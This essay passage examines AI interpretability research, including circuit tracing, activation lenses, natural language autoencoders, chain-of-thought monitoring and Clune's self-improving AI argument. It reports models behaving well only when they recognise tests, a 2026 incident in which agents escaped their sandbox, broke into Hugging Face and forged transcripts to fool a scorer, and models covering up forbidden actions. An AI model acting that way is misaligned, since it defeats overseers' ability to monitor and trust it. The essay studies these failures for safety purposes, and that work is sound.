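| a·ReLU(x) + b·ReLU(−x) | a = 1.5, b = 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Kumar and colleagues call the disorder in the trained network a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network represents one idea, such as the shape of an eye socket, several times. It is entangled because changing one thing also changes others that should be independent. They found the same contrast with two other Picbreeder images, and the disorder persisted when they trained networks that used only ReLU neurons. To check whether the disorder came only from how they had examined the neurons, they combined activations differently and changed many weights at once, but the trained network still looked disordered.

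AI-GAs may still be hard to understand. People chose what to keep on Picbreeder, and because people like symmetry and recognisable objects, they may have selected for tidy networks without knowing it. An AI-GA that selects agents for winning at games would not favour tidy networks in this way unless its builders added something to imitate human taste.

The search method alone doesn't explain the result either. An earlier experiment used the same kind of evolution, but with Picbreeder images as fixed targets and no human guidance. Its networks had more neurons and connections than the original Picbreeder networks, which suggests that the lack of a fixed goal matters more than evolution. That would favour the open-ended parts of an AI-GA, such as a system that keeps inventing new environments, but not automatic search in general.

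Generalizing from skulls to language models is a much larger step, because the trained network saw one picture, while a language model learns from an enormous variety of text. Kumar and colleagues suggest training a network on two skulls, then four, then many more, since at some point it might work better to represent symmetry once. Nobody knows whether it would. Gradient descent did find a single tidy method for clock addition, but that was a simple task, and training included a penalty on large weights.

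Their evidence from language models is mostly about behaviour. GPT-3 correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but got 10 for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests that it did not use one general method of adding. GPT-4 gets both right, perhaps because it has a general method or because it has enough separate ones. We can't tell which from its answers, just as we can't tell which kind of network drew the skull, because either kind can produce a perfect picture.

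### Are there still two paths?

Clune's comparison depends on telling the two paths apart, which is getting harder. Leading laboratories mostly follow the manual path, but Google DeepMind has also shown that a search can find a competitive learning rule. It has also used AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini models to generate changes, to speed up part of Gemini's training.

Clune thought that whichever path reached general AI first would help the other along. Language models have started to do this before reaching general AI, by suggesting changes to the code and algorithms people use to build new models. This is not a complete AI-GA, because people still decide what to search over and what counts as an improvement.

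Calling a design "manual" is a weaker sign than it used to be that anyone understands it. A researcher may accept an AI's change after working out why it helps, or just because the test score went up. Both count as human decisions, but only the researcher who understood the change can explain it when it causes trouble.

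## Can understanding arrive in time?

Clune's argument ends with a deadline, because what matters is how much people understand when they first build very powerful AI.

AI laboratories have since started to plan around this deadline, and it has changed what their researchers try to understand.

### A target for 2027

In 2023, Chris Olah, who had moved from OpenAI to the AI company Anthropic, was still writing about foundations. His *Interpretability Dreams*, published that year, treats superposition as the problem to solve first and large models as a later challenge.

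Two years later, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He described something like an MRI scan for AI, which would find a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power.

Amodei's own forecasts suggest this would be hard. He would bet strongly on having a reliable scan for even very advanced AI by 2030 to 2035, but he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If the scan took that long, such AI could come three to nine years before it.

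Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more. That would make the share found about 3 percent at most. (These features came from sparse autoencoders, so anyone who doubts that autoencoders find the right units will doubt the percentage too.)

Amodei suggested several ways to gain time, including more researchers and controls on chip exports to China. He thought the controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could spend waiting for interpretability to improve. Even a two-year lead would not close a three-year gap. But Amodei thought partial progress would still help, because each advance makes some problems easier to find.

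### Full explanations or useful ones?

Neel Nanda, who led the work on clock addition, was less hopeful. He told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in 2025 that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. That December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that their team at Google DeepMind had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. The team would now choose problems that matter for the safety of general AI and use whatever method solves them.

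One reason was that they were disappointed with the field's progress, including their own. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, whose errors did not seem to be going away. They had also predicted that classifiers built on autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly wrong.

Another obstacle is self-repair. When researchers remove one part of a network, other parts compensate, much like the backup neurons that make circuits hard to find. Models that act as agents are even harder to understand, because they write long texts, use tools and react to the results. Writing 10,000 tokens takes about 10,000 runs of the network, and each run depends on what the agent wrote before.

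The DeepMind team's favourite example of the alternative is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent. They had made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, without having to work out how Sonnet recognises a test, and sparse autoencoders did no better. However, researchers who alter a model this way have to check that the new behaviour isn't just a side effect of the alteration.

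The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years. It gives extra weight to the next two to five years, because it thinks general AI might arrive in that time.

Leo Gao, who has worked on sparse transformers at OpenAI, replied in a personal essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compared the pragmatic approach to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time, which can confuse and mislead the programmer. A proper debugger, he said, may reveal several false assumptions at once. He also argued that general AI will probably look very different from current models, so a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning.

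Gao measured progress by comparing circuits. In 2022, researchers explained a simple language task with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. His team's sparse models handle tasks of roughly similar difficulty with about six channels and neurons. But those were new models his team had built to be readable, and Gao's next goal was a readable version of GPT-1, a model from 2018. He also acknowledged that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of explanations.

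One reader objected that the goal was unattainable, because answering any question about a model with certainty requires ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network that would change the answer, and a person cannot take in that much detail. Another reader defended ambitious work because a model under pressure to pass a simple check may learn to get around it, while a deeper explanation might be harder to evade. That reader would call an agenda "promising" if it could produce results with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of help from AI. This may be a sensible standard for science, but ten years is the high end of Amodei's estimate.

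People also disagree about whether planning for deadlines is good for research at all. A critic of the DeepMind post pointed out that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful, let alone within ten years. Someone else replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts discusses some sceptics' more basic worry that accurate explanations become more complex as systems do, until they are useless to people. He replies that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on understanding. This is a good reason to think that understanding networks is possible, but a weaker reason to expect it soon, since biologists have been at work for centuries.

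Anthropic has also moved towards the pragmatic side. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully explaining how models work, but over the past year has shifted towards research that can help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. For work that starts in December 2026, that means by June 2028 at the latest.

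Lindsey's reasons are mostly about events, such as Claude and other models attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know why the models did this. Anthropic also wants to catch such behaviour as it happens and predict how training will affect future models. The team still does some basic science, but its schedule is closer to Clune's fourth step than to Gao's programme, because the team focuses on what people can find out about the models they have now.

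### Tracing one answer

Amodei's main example of recent progress was circuit tracing, which reconstructs the steps that led a model to one particular answer, such as those from Dallas to Texas to Austin. The procedure works roughly like this:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record its activations.
2. Replace its neurons with the features of a transcoder that has learned to imitate them, and add a correction for whatever the transcoder gets wrong on this prompt.
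3. Freeze the attention heads' choices of which tokens to read. One can then calculate how much each active feature contributes directly to each later one.
4. Work backwards from the answer, keeping only the strongest contributions.
5. Check the result by changing features in the original model. If "Texas" is really a step, replacing it with "California" should change the answer to Sacramento.

In their 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers reported that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published come from that quarter.

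The unsuccessful cases are not surprising, given the method. Step 2 leaves the correction unexplained, so a large correction leaves a large gap in the explanation. Step 3 takes the attention patterns as given, although an answer may depend mainly on why a head attended to one token and not another.

A success rate of one in four is useful for science because a researcher can choose the prompts, but an investigator has to explain whatever the model did. If an incident depended on three decisions, and tracing each had an independent one-in-four chance of working, all three traces would succeed in only one of 64 cases. Amodei expected a model to contain millions of circuits, of which people had found a small number by hand.

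### Reading words from the middle layers

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to read what neurons add, gives up the steps between concepts and lists only the concepts. Gurnee and colleagues compute it with one table of numbers per layer:

J = average of (change in the final layer ÷ small change in layer ℓ)
word scores = W · norm(J h)

Here h is the residual stream at layer ℓ, norm is a standard rescaling, and W is the table the model uses to turn its final layer into a score for each token. The average covers a thousand prompts and includes effects on both the current token and later ones. For a stream of 4,096 numbers, J has about 16.8 million entries. J replaces all the layers after ℓ, so the reader sees which words the activation would typically lead the model to say.

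The averaging separates general meaning from accidents of context. Take two imaginary patterns of activation and their effects on the score for "rabbit" in three texts:

| Pattern | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 9 | −4 | −5 | 0 |

The lens will connect A with "rabbit" and B with nothing in particular. This is sensible if we want to know what a pattern means in general. But someone using the lens to investigate text 1 would miss B, which has the larger effect there.

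Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting. The lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the model counted, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. The lens also showed "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code. In some safety tests, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", and removing those representations could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not shown before.

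When the team suppressed everything the lens can read, the model still wrote fluently but had trouble with more complex silent reasoning. This suggests that the lens would probably pick up some trace of an elaborate secret plan, but might miss a harmful habit that needs no such reasoning.

The original lens has trouble with concepts that take more than one token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, trace some of the noise to token positions that corrupt the average. Their improved version sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate table for each, and learns how to combine the tables, mostly by discarding the bad ones. It finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. But *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* points out that the space the lens reads is only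 meant to approximate the model's working concepts.

### Translating activations into text

A list of words such as "fake" and "reward" doesn't show how the words are related. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) instead train a language model to describe an activation in ordinary sentences.

Nobody has a list of correct descriptions to train on, so they use a second model as a test. The first model, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a text z. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to recover the activation:

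z = verbaliser(h)
ĥ = reconstructor(z)
loss = |h − ĥ|²

The verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one h comes from. The team first trains both models on summaries of the text that the activation came from, because the verbaliser otherwise writes nonsense. The team then trains the verbaliser with reinforcement learning, giving a higher reward to descriptions that lead to better reconstructions.

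The team scores the result by comparing the loss with the natural variation in the activations. A score of 0 means the result is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means it is perfect. The summaries alone score about 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished systems reach 0.6 to 0.8. The score rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. If going from 1,000 steps to 10,000 adds 0.1, adding another 0.1 would take about 90,000 more steps.

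The descriptions have been useful in practice. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led the team to training data in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions match something that affects the output. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the descriptions at the end of the line mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". They edited the description to mention a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. When they added enough of it, the model usually rhymed with "mouse" or "house", but the steering worked only about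 half the time. This may be because the plan is spread over several tokens or matters most at another layer.

The verbaliser's descriptions also contain false details. If a text mentions a royal dynasty, the description may name a king who isn't in the text. The general theme is usually right, and a claim that recurs over several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that one can't trace which part of an activation led to a given claim, so the verbaliser may describe thoughts that aren't there, including the ones a monitor is looking for.

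The descriptions can also leave things out. At a score of 0.7, they miss 30 percent of the variation. A concept responsible for 1 percent of the variation could be absent from every description and lower the score by no more than about 0.01, and a dangerous intention might be responsible for just as little.

### How reliable is reliable enough?

Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools of this kind on its models in production, but Lindsey does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, and the errors above support that view.

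A tool that is usually right can still be a poor alarm for rare events. Suppose 10 conversations in a million are dangerous, and a monitor catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. It will raise 9 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. People could investigate them all if they had enough time, or filter them with a second method, but a single alarm wouldn't justify shutting a model down.

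The same tool is more useful in an investigation. The investigator already knows something went wrong and can treat a description as a suggestion, then test it by changing the prompt or searching the training data. False suggestions waste time, but they needn't lead to a false conclusion.

It is hard to measure how often a monitor misses something. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had no direct way to check whether a model had recognised a test, so they compared cases where recognition should be more or less likely. The tool's descriptions mentioned being in a test more often for test transcripts than for real users' conversations, and less often after the team made the tests more realistic. This is good evidence that the tool picks up recognition of tests, but it doesn't show how many cases the tool misses.

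### Models that write less down

Developers have had an easier way to follow what a model is doing, one that requires no understanding of the network. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called the chain of thought, which a person or another AI can read. This works because a model that can't solve a problem in one go has to put its intermediate results somewhere, and it puts them in the text.

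A more capable network can do more of a plan's steps without writing them down. Suppose a plan takes six steps. If the model can do only one at a time without writing, a reader will see most of the plan. If it can do all six, the reader may see only the action at the end.

Lindsey reports that this has begun to happen. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found that monitors can learn less from GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning than from that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's result measures what a model can do silently, which doesn't prove that it will hide anything, while OpenAI's measures how much the written reasoning reveals. Still, the results from both companies suggest that written reasoning may be becoming a less complete record of how models solve problems.

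The UK's AI Security Institute defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from all the available evidence, what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Its *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could get worse as AI develops. Clune and Amodei both described a race in which understanding has to catch up. If models' written reasoning becomes less informative, tools that read activations will have to improve just to replace the lost information.

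In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that researchers from two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating, and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. The agents had looked for ways to edit their own transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found small successful forgeries in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out that it had missed better ones.

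Henry did a keyword search of METR's 91-page report and found no mention of activations or interpretability. METR could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's own researchers couldn't either. The search can't rule out that someone examined the model's internals, but there is no sign that this contributed to the published account.

The incident also gives some support to the simpler method. OpenAI says the chain-of-thought monitor it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it wasn't running at the time. Clune wrote about what people understand when powerful AI arrives, but it also matters whether they are using the tools they already have.

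### Can AI do the explaining?

The obvious way to speed up this work is to have AI do it. An AI system can collect texts that activate a neuron, suggest what they have in common, write new texts to test that suggestion, and revise it. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents an open-source system for interpreting the features of sparse autoencoders, which are far too numerous for people to examine one by one. Cammarata proposes using large numbers of AI agents to run such experiments directly on neurons and circuits. This is the kind of AI assistance that Hubinger had in mind.

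No one seems to have published what it costs for agents to describe a neuron. If it cost ten cents, describing all 1.33 million neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model would cost $133,000, compared with nearly $5 million at the rate Zimmermann and colleagues paid people. But the cost per neuron won't stay constant as models grow, because each experiment has to run a larger network.

A rough calculation shows how the work scales. The largest Gemma 3 model has 100 times as many parameters as the smallest and about 36 times as many neurons. Assume that running a model costs in proportion to its parameters, and that a developer trains a model 100 times as large on 100 times as much text:

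| Task | Increase in cost |
|---|---|
| Training the model | 10,000× |
| Testing every neuron | 3,600× |
| Testing every pair of neurons | about 130,000× |

The cost of describing every neuron grows more slowly than the cost of training, so a developer who can afford to train a larger network can probably afford to describe its neurons too. The cost of testing every pair of neurons grows much faster than the cost of describing each one. Most pairs presumably don't matter, and good methods will skip them, but then somebody has to show that the skipped pairs are harmless. Automation therefore seems to help more with the number of neurons than with their interactions.

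The calculation leaves out the agents' fees and assumes that each neuron needs the same number of experiments in every model. If larger models have subtler neurons, the cost will rise faster than calculated. Outsiders also can't confirm that the methods work on the most advanced models. testingthewaters thinks at least some of Goodfire's results should carry over, but notes that the laboratories don't publish their architectures.

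Checking the explanations may be harder than producing them. If people check 300 randomly chosen descriptions and find no errors, they can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all the descriptions are wrong. But in the largest Gemma 3 model, 1 percent is about 13,000 descriptions. A random sample will also probably miss a handful of neurons that matter only in a rare, dangerous case.

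Another AI can check every description, as in Goodfire's simulation test, but a checker with the same blind spot as the explainer will miss the explainer's mistakes. Cammarata describes an error involving the neuron for the Titanic. A tool reported that the neuron had several unrelated jobs, but in many of those cases it was detecting that "boat" was about to come next. The tool missed this because it looked only at the preceding text. A person found the error by studying one neuron closely, but an automated system with the same design would repeat it wherever a neuron detects an upcoming word.

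Researchers can plant a fault in a model themselves so that they know what an investigation should find. Amodei describes an experiment in which a team at Anthropic gave a model a flaw and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents that could read descriptions of the model's activations found the cause more often than those that couldn't, and they sometimes found it without seeing the training data that had misaligned the model.

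This is the most convincing test of automated interpretability, because the experimenters know the right answer. But people have already thought of any flaw they plant, and it may be easier to describe in words than one that develops during ordinary training. The agents are also, as far as anyone knows, trying to help the investigators. If a developer relies on a new model to explain its successor, and the new model has reasons to protect the successor, its explanations could be fluent and consistent but wrong about what matters most.

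## If large networks are opaque anyway, does extra opacity matter?

Clune suggested that large networks might be so hard to understand that it would not matter if an AI-GA produced something even harder to understand. This is true only if, past some level of opacity, adding more changes no outcome that anyone cares about.

Some tasks are already so hard that making them harder makes no practical difference. Suppose a burglar has time to try 1,000 combinations on a lock. Adding a fourth digit to a three-digit lock cuts the chance that he opens it from 100 percent to 10 percent. But a 21-digit lock is no safer in practice than a 20-digit one, unless he finds a much faster way to try combinations.

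### A model with invented numbers

Let c be the complexity of an AI system and t the strength of the tools for understanding it. Suppose the system has a dangerous flaw, and the chance that its developers find the flaw in time is

P = 1/(1 + e^(c − t))

Only the gap between c and t matters. Now suppose that a system from the manual path has complexity c, and one from an AI-GA has complexity c + 1:

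| Gap on the manual path (c − t) | Chance of finding the flaw, manual path | Chance of finding the flaw, AI-GA | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 27% | 23 points |
| 2 | 12% | 5% | 7 points |
| 8 | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0.02 points |

These numbers are invented. Nobody has measured complexity or tools on such a scale, and the real curve could have a different shape. But the model does show that Clune's claim holds only in a case like the last of the three, where developers on the manual path would almost certainly miss the flaw anyway. Even an AI-GA that added ten units of complexity could do little further damage there, because the developers' chance of finding the flaw could fall by only 0.03 points, compared with 12 when the gap is 2.

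Better tools move a system out of the last row. If t rises by 6, a gap of 8 becomes a gap of 2, and the extra opacity lowers the chance of finding the flaw by 7 percentage points instead of 0.02. Progress in interpretability therefore makes the difference between the two paths matter more, at least until the tools are good enough to find the flaw in either system. Someone who dismisses the extra opacity of AI-GAs is assuming that the tools will stay far behind.

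More effort can have a similar effect, because many attempts that each have a tiny chance of success can together have a much larger one. If 1,000 AI agents each made an independent attempt at the case in the last row, the chance that at least one would find the flaw would be about 28 percent on the manual path and 12 percent for the AI-GA. Real agents would share blind spots, so their chances would be lower.

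Whether 0.02 percentage points is negligible also depends on how much harm the flaw could do. The difference amounts to one extra missed flaw for roughly every 4,700 flawed systems. That is easy to ignore if the flaw makes a chatbot recommend bad restaurants, but much harder to ignore if it could kill millions of people. Clune himself argued in 2019 that small chances deserve attention when the potential harm is great enough, and compared dangerous AI to an asteroid with a 1 percent chance of ending civilisation. One percent is nearly 50 times 0.02 percent, so his comparison doesn't settle whether the difference is negligible, but it does make "no outcome anyone cares about" a hard condition to meet.

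### Could the tools stay behind forever?

Clune's claim would be strongest if no tool could ever make large networks understandable. A month after his paper appeared, Yampolskiy (2019) argued in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that for some decisions of an advanced AI, no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible to people.

One of his examples is a network that uses a hundred facts about an applicant to approve or refuse a loan. An explanation that lists all hundred, with the network's weights, is accurate but useless. One that names the two most important facts is easy to follow but leaves out the other 98, which also contributed.

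Sometimes, however, the short explanation is also exact. Suppose the network adds up points and refuses anyone with a total below zero. Two missed payments subtract 60 points, and each of the other 98 facts can add at most half a point. Those facts can add no more than 49 points in total, so the network refuses every applicant with two missed payments. If each of the other facts could add a whole point, together they could outweigh the missed payments, and Yampolskiy would be right that the short explanation leaves out something important.

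His more general argument treats an explanation as a compressed copy of the model that keeps everything relevant to the decision. There are 2ᴺ strings of N bits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter ones, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. Fewer than one string in 500 can be shortened by ten bits or more. This is true of strings in general, but training doesn't pick networks at random. Nanda and colleagues, for example, replaced most of the neurons in their clock-addition network with short formulas. Lillicrap and Kording's point about balloons is a better reason to doubt that a large model has a short description, because it depends on what information the model must contain.

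Yampolskiy also treats an ideal explanation as a proof that a decision was correct. For example, a proof that a queen sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves could explain why a chess program made it. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that some true mathematical statements can't be proved within a given system of rules, and Yampolskiy infers that some decisions have no explanation. But someone investigating a dangerous AI usually wants to know why it made a decision, which doesn't require proving that the decision was correct. The network reached its decision by a finite calculation, and anyone with access can record every step.

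The limits of the human mind are a more serious obstacle. People can hold about seven items in short-term memory, while a computer can hold billions. Yampolskiy proposes measuring an algorithm by the minimum intelligence needed to understand it, which for some algorithms may be more than any person has. He used the same problem in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) as part of his argument that people can't control advanced AI at all. People already build and repair things that nobody can hold in mind at once, by writing things down and dividing the work. Whether that will work for a large network depends on whether its parts can be understood separately.

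Even if all of Yampolskiy's arguments succeed, they rule out only perfect explanations, and only for some decisions. Pomerleau's explanation of his steering network was far from perfect but still useful.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that explaining an advanced model in terms a person can grasp would mean compressing it about a billionfold, from terabytes of weights to perhaps a paragraph of less than a kilobyte. If this were possible, they say, the model itself could probably have been much simpler. A summary also tends to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

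They also point to disappointing results. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months studying Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and found a group of neurons that seemed to be involved in one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those neurons explained the model's performance less well.

The billionfold figure holds only if a single paragraph has to cover the whole model. An investigator can ask one question at a time, much as a reader can look up a fact in an encyclopedia without memorising the rest. The objection about unusual cases is harder to answer, because nobody can ask about a danger they haven't thought of. The article also predates the 2026 evidence that many neurons are readable, so its claim that the returns from this research have been "roughly nonexistent" now looks too harsh.

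Hendrycks and Hiscott still see hope for safety. They prefer to work from the top down, as meteorologists do. They look for patterns of activity across many neurons, then strengthen or suppress those patterns. Hendrycks and his colleagues have used these methods to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge from them. If this approach is reliable, the opacity of individual neurons matters less, but for a much more hopeful reason than Clune's.

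*The limited upside of interpretability* raises another doubt, that the behaviour of a general AI may be computationally irreducible. In that case, the most efficient way to predict what it will do is to run it in its actual environment. The essay accepts that rougher models might still make reliable predictions of limited scope.

Predictions of that kind could be enough for some safety work. Imagine a program that starts at zero and repeatedly adds either 2 or 4, choosing between them by a rule too complicated to predict. Nobody can know the total after a million steps without running the program, but it is certain to be even. It might be possible to rule out one dangerous behaviour in the same way. Nobody has yet found such a guarantee for a large language model, and Greenspan and colleagues are only starting to look for one.

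### One network, several tasks

So far, the model has had only one task, but developers have many reasons to look inside a network. They may want to recognise harmful requests, find out why something went wrong, or make sure that nothing else will. These tasks need different amounts of understanding, and the tools are better at some than at others. Here are some more invented numbers:

| Task | Strength of tools (t) | Chance of success, manual path (c = 10) | Chance of success, AI-GA (c = 11) |
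|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a harmful request | 14 | 98% | 95% |
| Find the cause of a known fault | 9 | 27% | 12% |
| Find a hidden fault | 2 | 0.03% | 0.01% |

The extra opacity makes no practical difference to the last task but more than halves the chance of success at the second, so there is no single point beyond which more opacity stops mattering. Today's tools show some of this unevenness, since they are better for explaining known problems than for catching unknown ones.

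Clune could reply that finding hidden faults may be the only task that matters, because explaining known faults won't help if a single hidden one is fatal. This reply is strong if developers would have no chance to recover from the first serious failure. But AI systems have already caused smaller incidents, and a developer who understands what caused them has a better chance of preventing a larger one. The reply also works only if hidden faults can't be found on either path.

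### Knowing how a network was made

People can also learn about a network without reading its weights. They may know which data it trained on, what behaviour the training rewarded, and why the designers included each part. For example, Anthropic's researchers traced Claude's unexpected Russian answers to badly translated training data. Fixing such a fault doesn't require understanding every neuron.

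In the model, we can treat knowledge of the design as an addition to the tools. Suppose it is worth 2 units and only the developers on the manual path have it. If their gap was 2, it is now 0, and their chance of finding the flaw rises from 12 to 50 percent, while the AI-GA's developers still have a 5 percent chance. But if the gap was 8, the same knowledge raises the chance only from 0.03 to 0.25 percent. Design knowledge is a good reason to prefer the manual path if the tools are fairly close to adequate, but only a weak reason if they are nowhere near adequate.

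Designing modules by hand may also give us less understanding than it seems. The designers would know what each module was for, but they might not know what dozens or hundreds of modules do together. Clune asks readers to imagine debugging such a machine. Nobody can read all of a large model's training data either. And an automatic search can leave useful records, like the archive that exposed the cheating in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

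Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, call AI self-improvement "fraught with danger" and propose a compromise in which human researchers and AI systems do AI research together, from the first ideas to the experiments. People who had taken part would presumably know more about why a system was designed as it was. How much more would depend on whether they contributed to the reasoning or just approved whatever scored well.

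### Unreadable networks and unknown values

Not knowing how an AI works is different from not knowing what its goal is. Nobody can interpret all the weights of a strong chess network, for example, but everyone knows that its goal is to win. Clune discusses the two problems separately and expects both to be worse with AI-GAs.

The difference in values matters most when networks are unreadable. Suppose 10 percent of systems from the manual path and 30 percent of those from AI-GAs have dangerous values, and a dangerous system always causes harm unless its developers catch it. If their tools catch 99 percent of dangerous systems, 0.1 percent of manual-path systems and 0.3 percent of AI-GA systems cause harm. If the tools catch almost none, the figures are about 10 and 30 percent. The difference in opacity then no longer matters, as Clune suggested, but the harm rate for AI-GAs is about 20 percentage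 points higher than for the manual path, instead of 0.2.

Yampolskiy quotes Bill Hibbard's warning that people who can't understand an AI's thoughts won't be able to work out the effects of conflicts between its interests and theirs. So if Clune is right about opacity, AI-GA researchers have more reason to worry about the values of the systems they build, which fits Clune's call for safety research specific to AI-GAs.

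An AI's behaviour may not be enough to reveal its values. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (2025) points out that when people can't see how a model makes decisions, it is hard to know whether those decisions come from sound reasoning, accidental correlations or misaligned goals. Researchers changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations and showed that its good behaviour in tests depended partly on recognising that it was being tested. Checking values may therefore require some access to the mechanism, though much less than full understanding. Extra opacity would matter a great deal if it blocked this access.

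### Why not reject both paths?

If systems from both paths are too opaque to check, that could be a reason to build neither, at least for now. Likewise, when inspectors can't check either of two aircraft, the usual response is to ground both.

A 2026 statement reprinted by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warns that AI capabilities may accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It concludes that society may need the option to buy time. David Krueger of the University of Montreal was harsher in an interview with the publication Foom, calling current research on self-improving AI "unconscionable" and accusing the field of treating it like an obscure mathematical problem.

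If the tools gained one unit a year while the systems stayed the same, six years would cut the gap from 8 to 2 and raise the chance of finding the flaw from 0.03 percent to 12 percent. If the systems also gained one unit a year, waiting would achieve nothing. Any benefit from a delay therefore depends on whether it holds back the systems more than the tools, and on whether competitors also slow down.

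Clune's answer depends in large part on whether others would build an AI-GA anyway. In 2019, he wrote that he struggled to think of a powerful technology that humanity had not invented soon after it became able to. He argued that if somebody will build one, people should know about the path and start preparing for its risks. He added that the decision to publish had not been easy and that very intelligent people disagreed with it.

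The argument from inevitability is weaker than it looks, because it leaves the timing open. Clune's own fourth step makes the timing critical, so even a few years could matter. The gap could also widen quickly. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports Clark's worry that today's alignment techniques "may break under recursive self-improvement" as AI systems become much smarter. AI could also improve the tools, but nobody knows whether the tools or the systems would improve faster.

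### What does Clune say now?

Clune is now building this kind of AI. His company, Recursive Superintelligence, launched publicly in May 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, the company announced that AI that improves itself through open-ended algorithms is the fastest path to superintelligence. His co-founder Tim Rocktäschel describes an "information barrier", the point at which knowledge grows too fast for people to keep up. Recursive wants to break through it. If it did so in AI research, people might struggle to understand both the designs and the weights of new systems.

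In Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI* (2026), Recursive's chief executive, Richard Socher, says the company's automated research system can already outperform years of human optimization, and that this advantage will grow as its research loops run on their own.

The company released its first model, Flint, in October. Constantin (2026) reports in *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI* that a small team of people and AI agents built it from scratch in under four months. The automated system worked on the training data, training methods and code, and searched for the architecture. It went against common practice by compressing the model's output layer to 4 bits per number to save memory. People can easily describe this choice and the reason for it, so automation has not made every part of the design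 opaque.

Flint also makes it possible to test Clune's old assumption. Anyone can download it, and it is a mixture of experts with 40 billion parameters, of which 2.5 billion are active on each token. It is similar in size to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model whose neurons Goodfire examined. Researchers could run the same tests on both to see whether the more automated design has less readable neurons. The comparison would be imperfect, because the two models differ in many other ways and AI probably helped with Qwen too.

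Clune defends his work in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, an essay he wrote after co-founding the company. He says he has lost sleep over the question for many years, and gives three reasons for going ahead. He expects superintelligence to do more good than harm, for example by curing diseases and creating abundance. He believes self-improving AI is inevitable, so people who care about safety should help build it. And he thinks the same open-ended algorithms can make AI safer by automatically searching for a model's surprising abilities and failures so developers can fix them.

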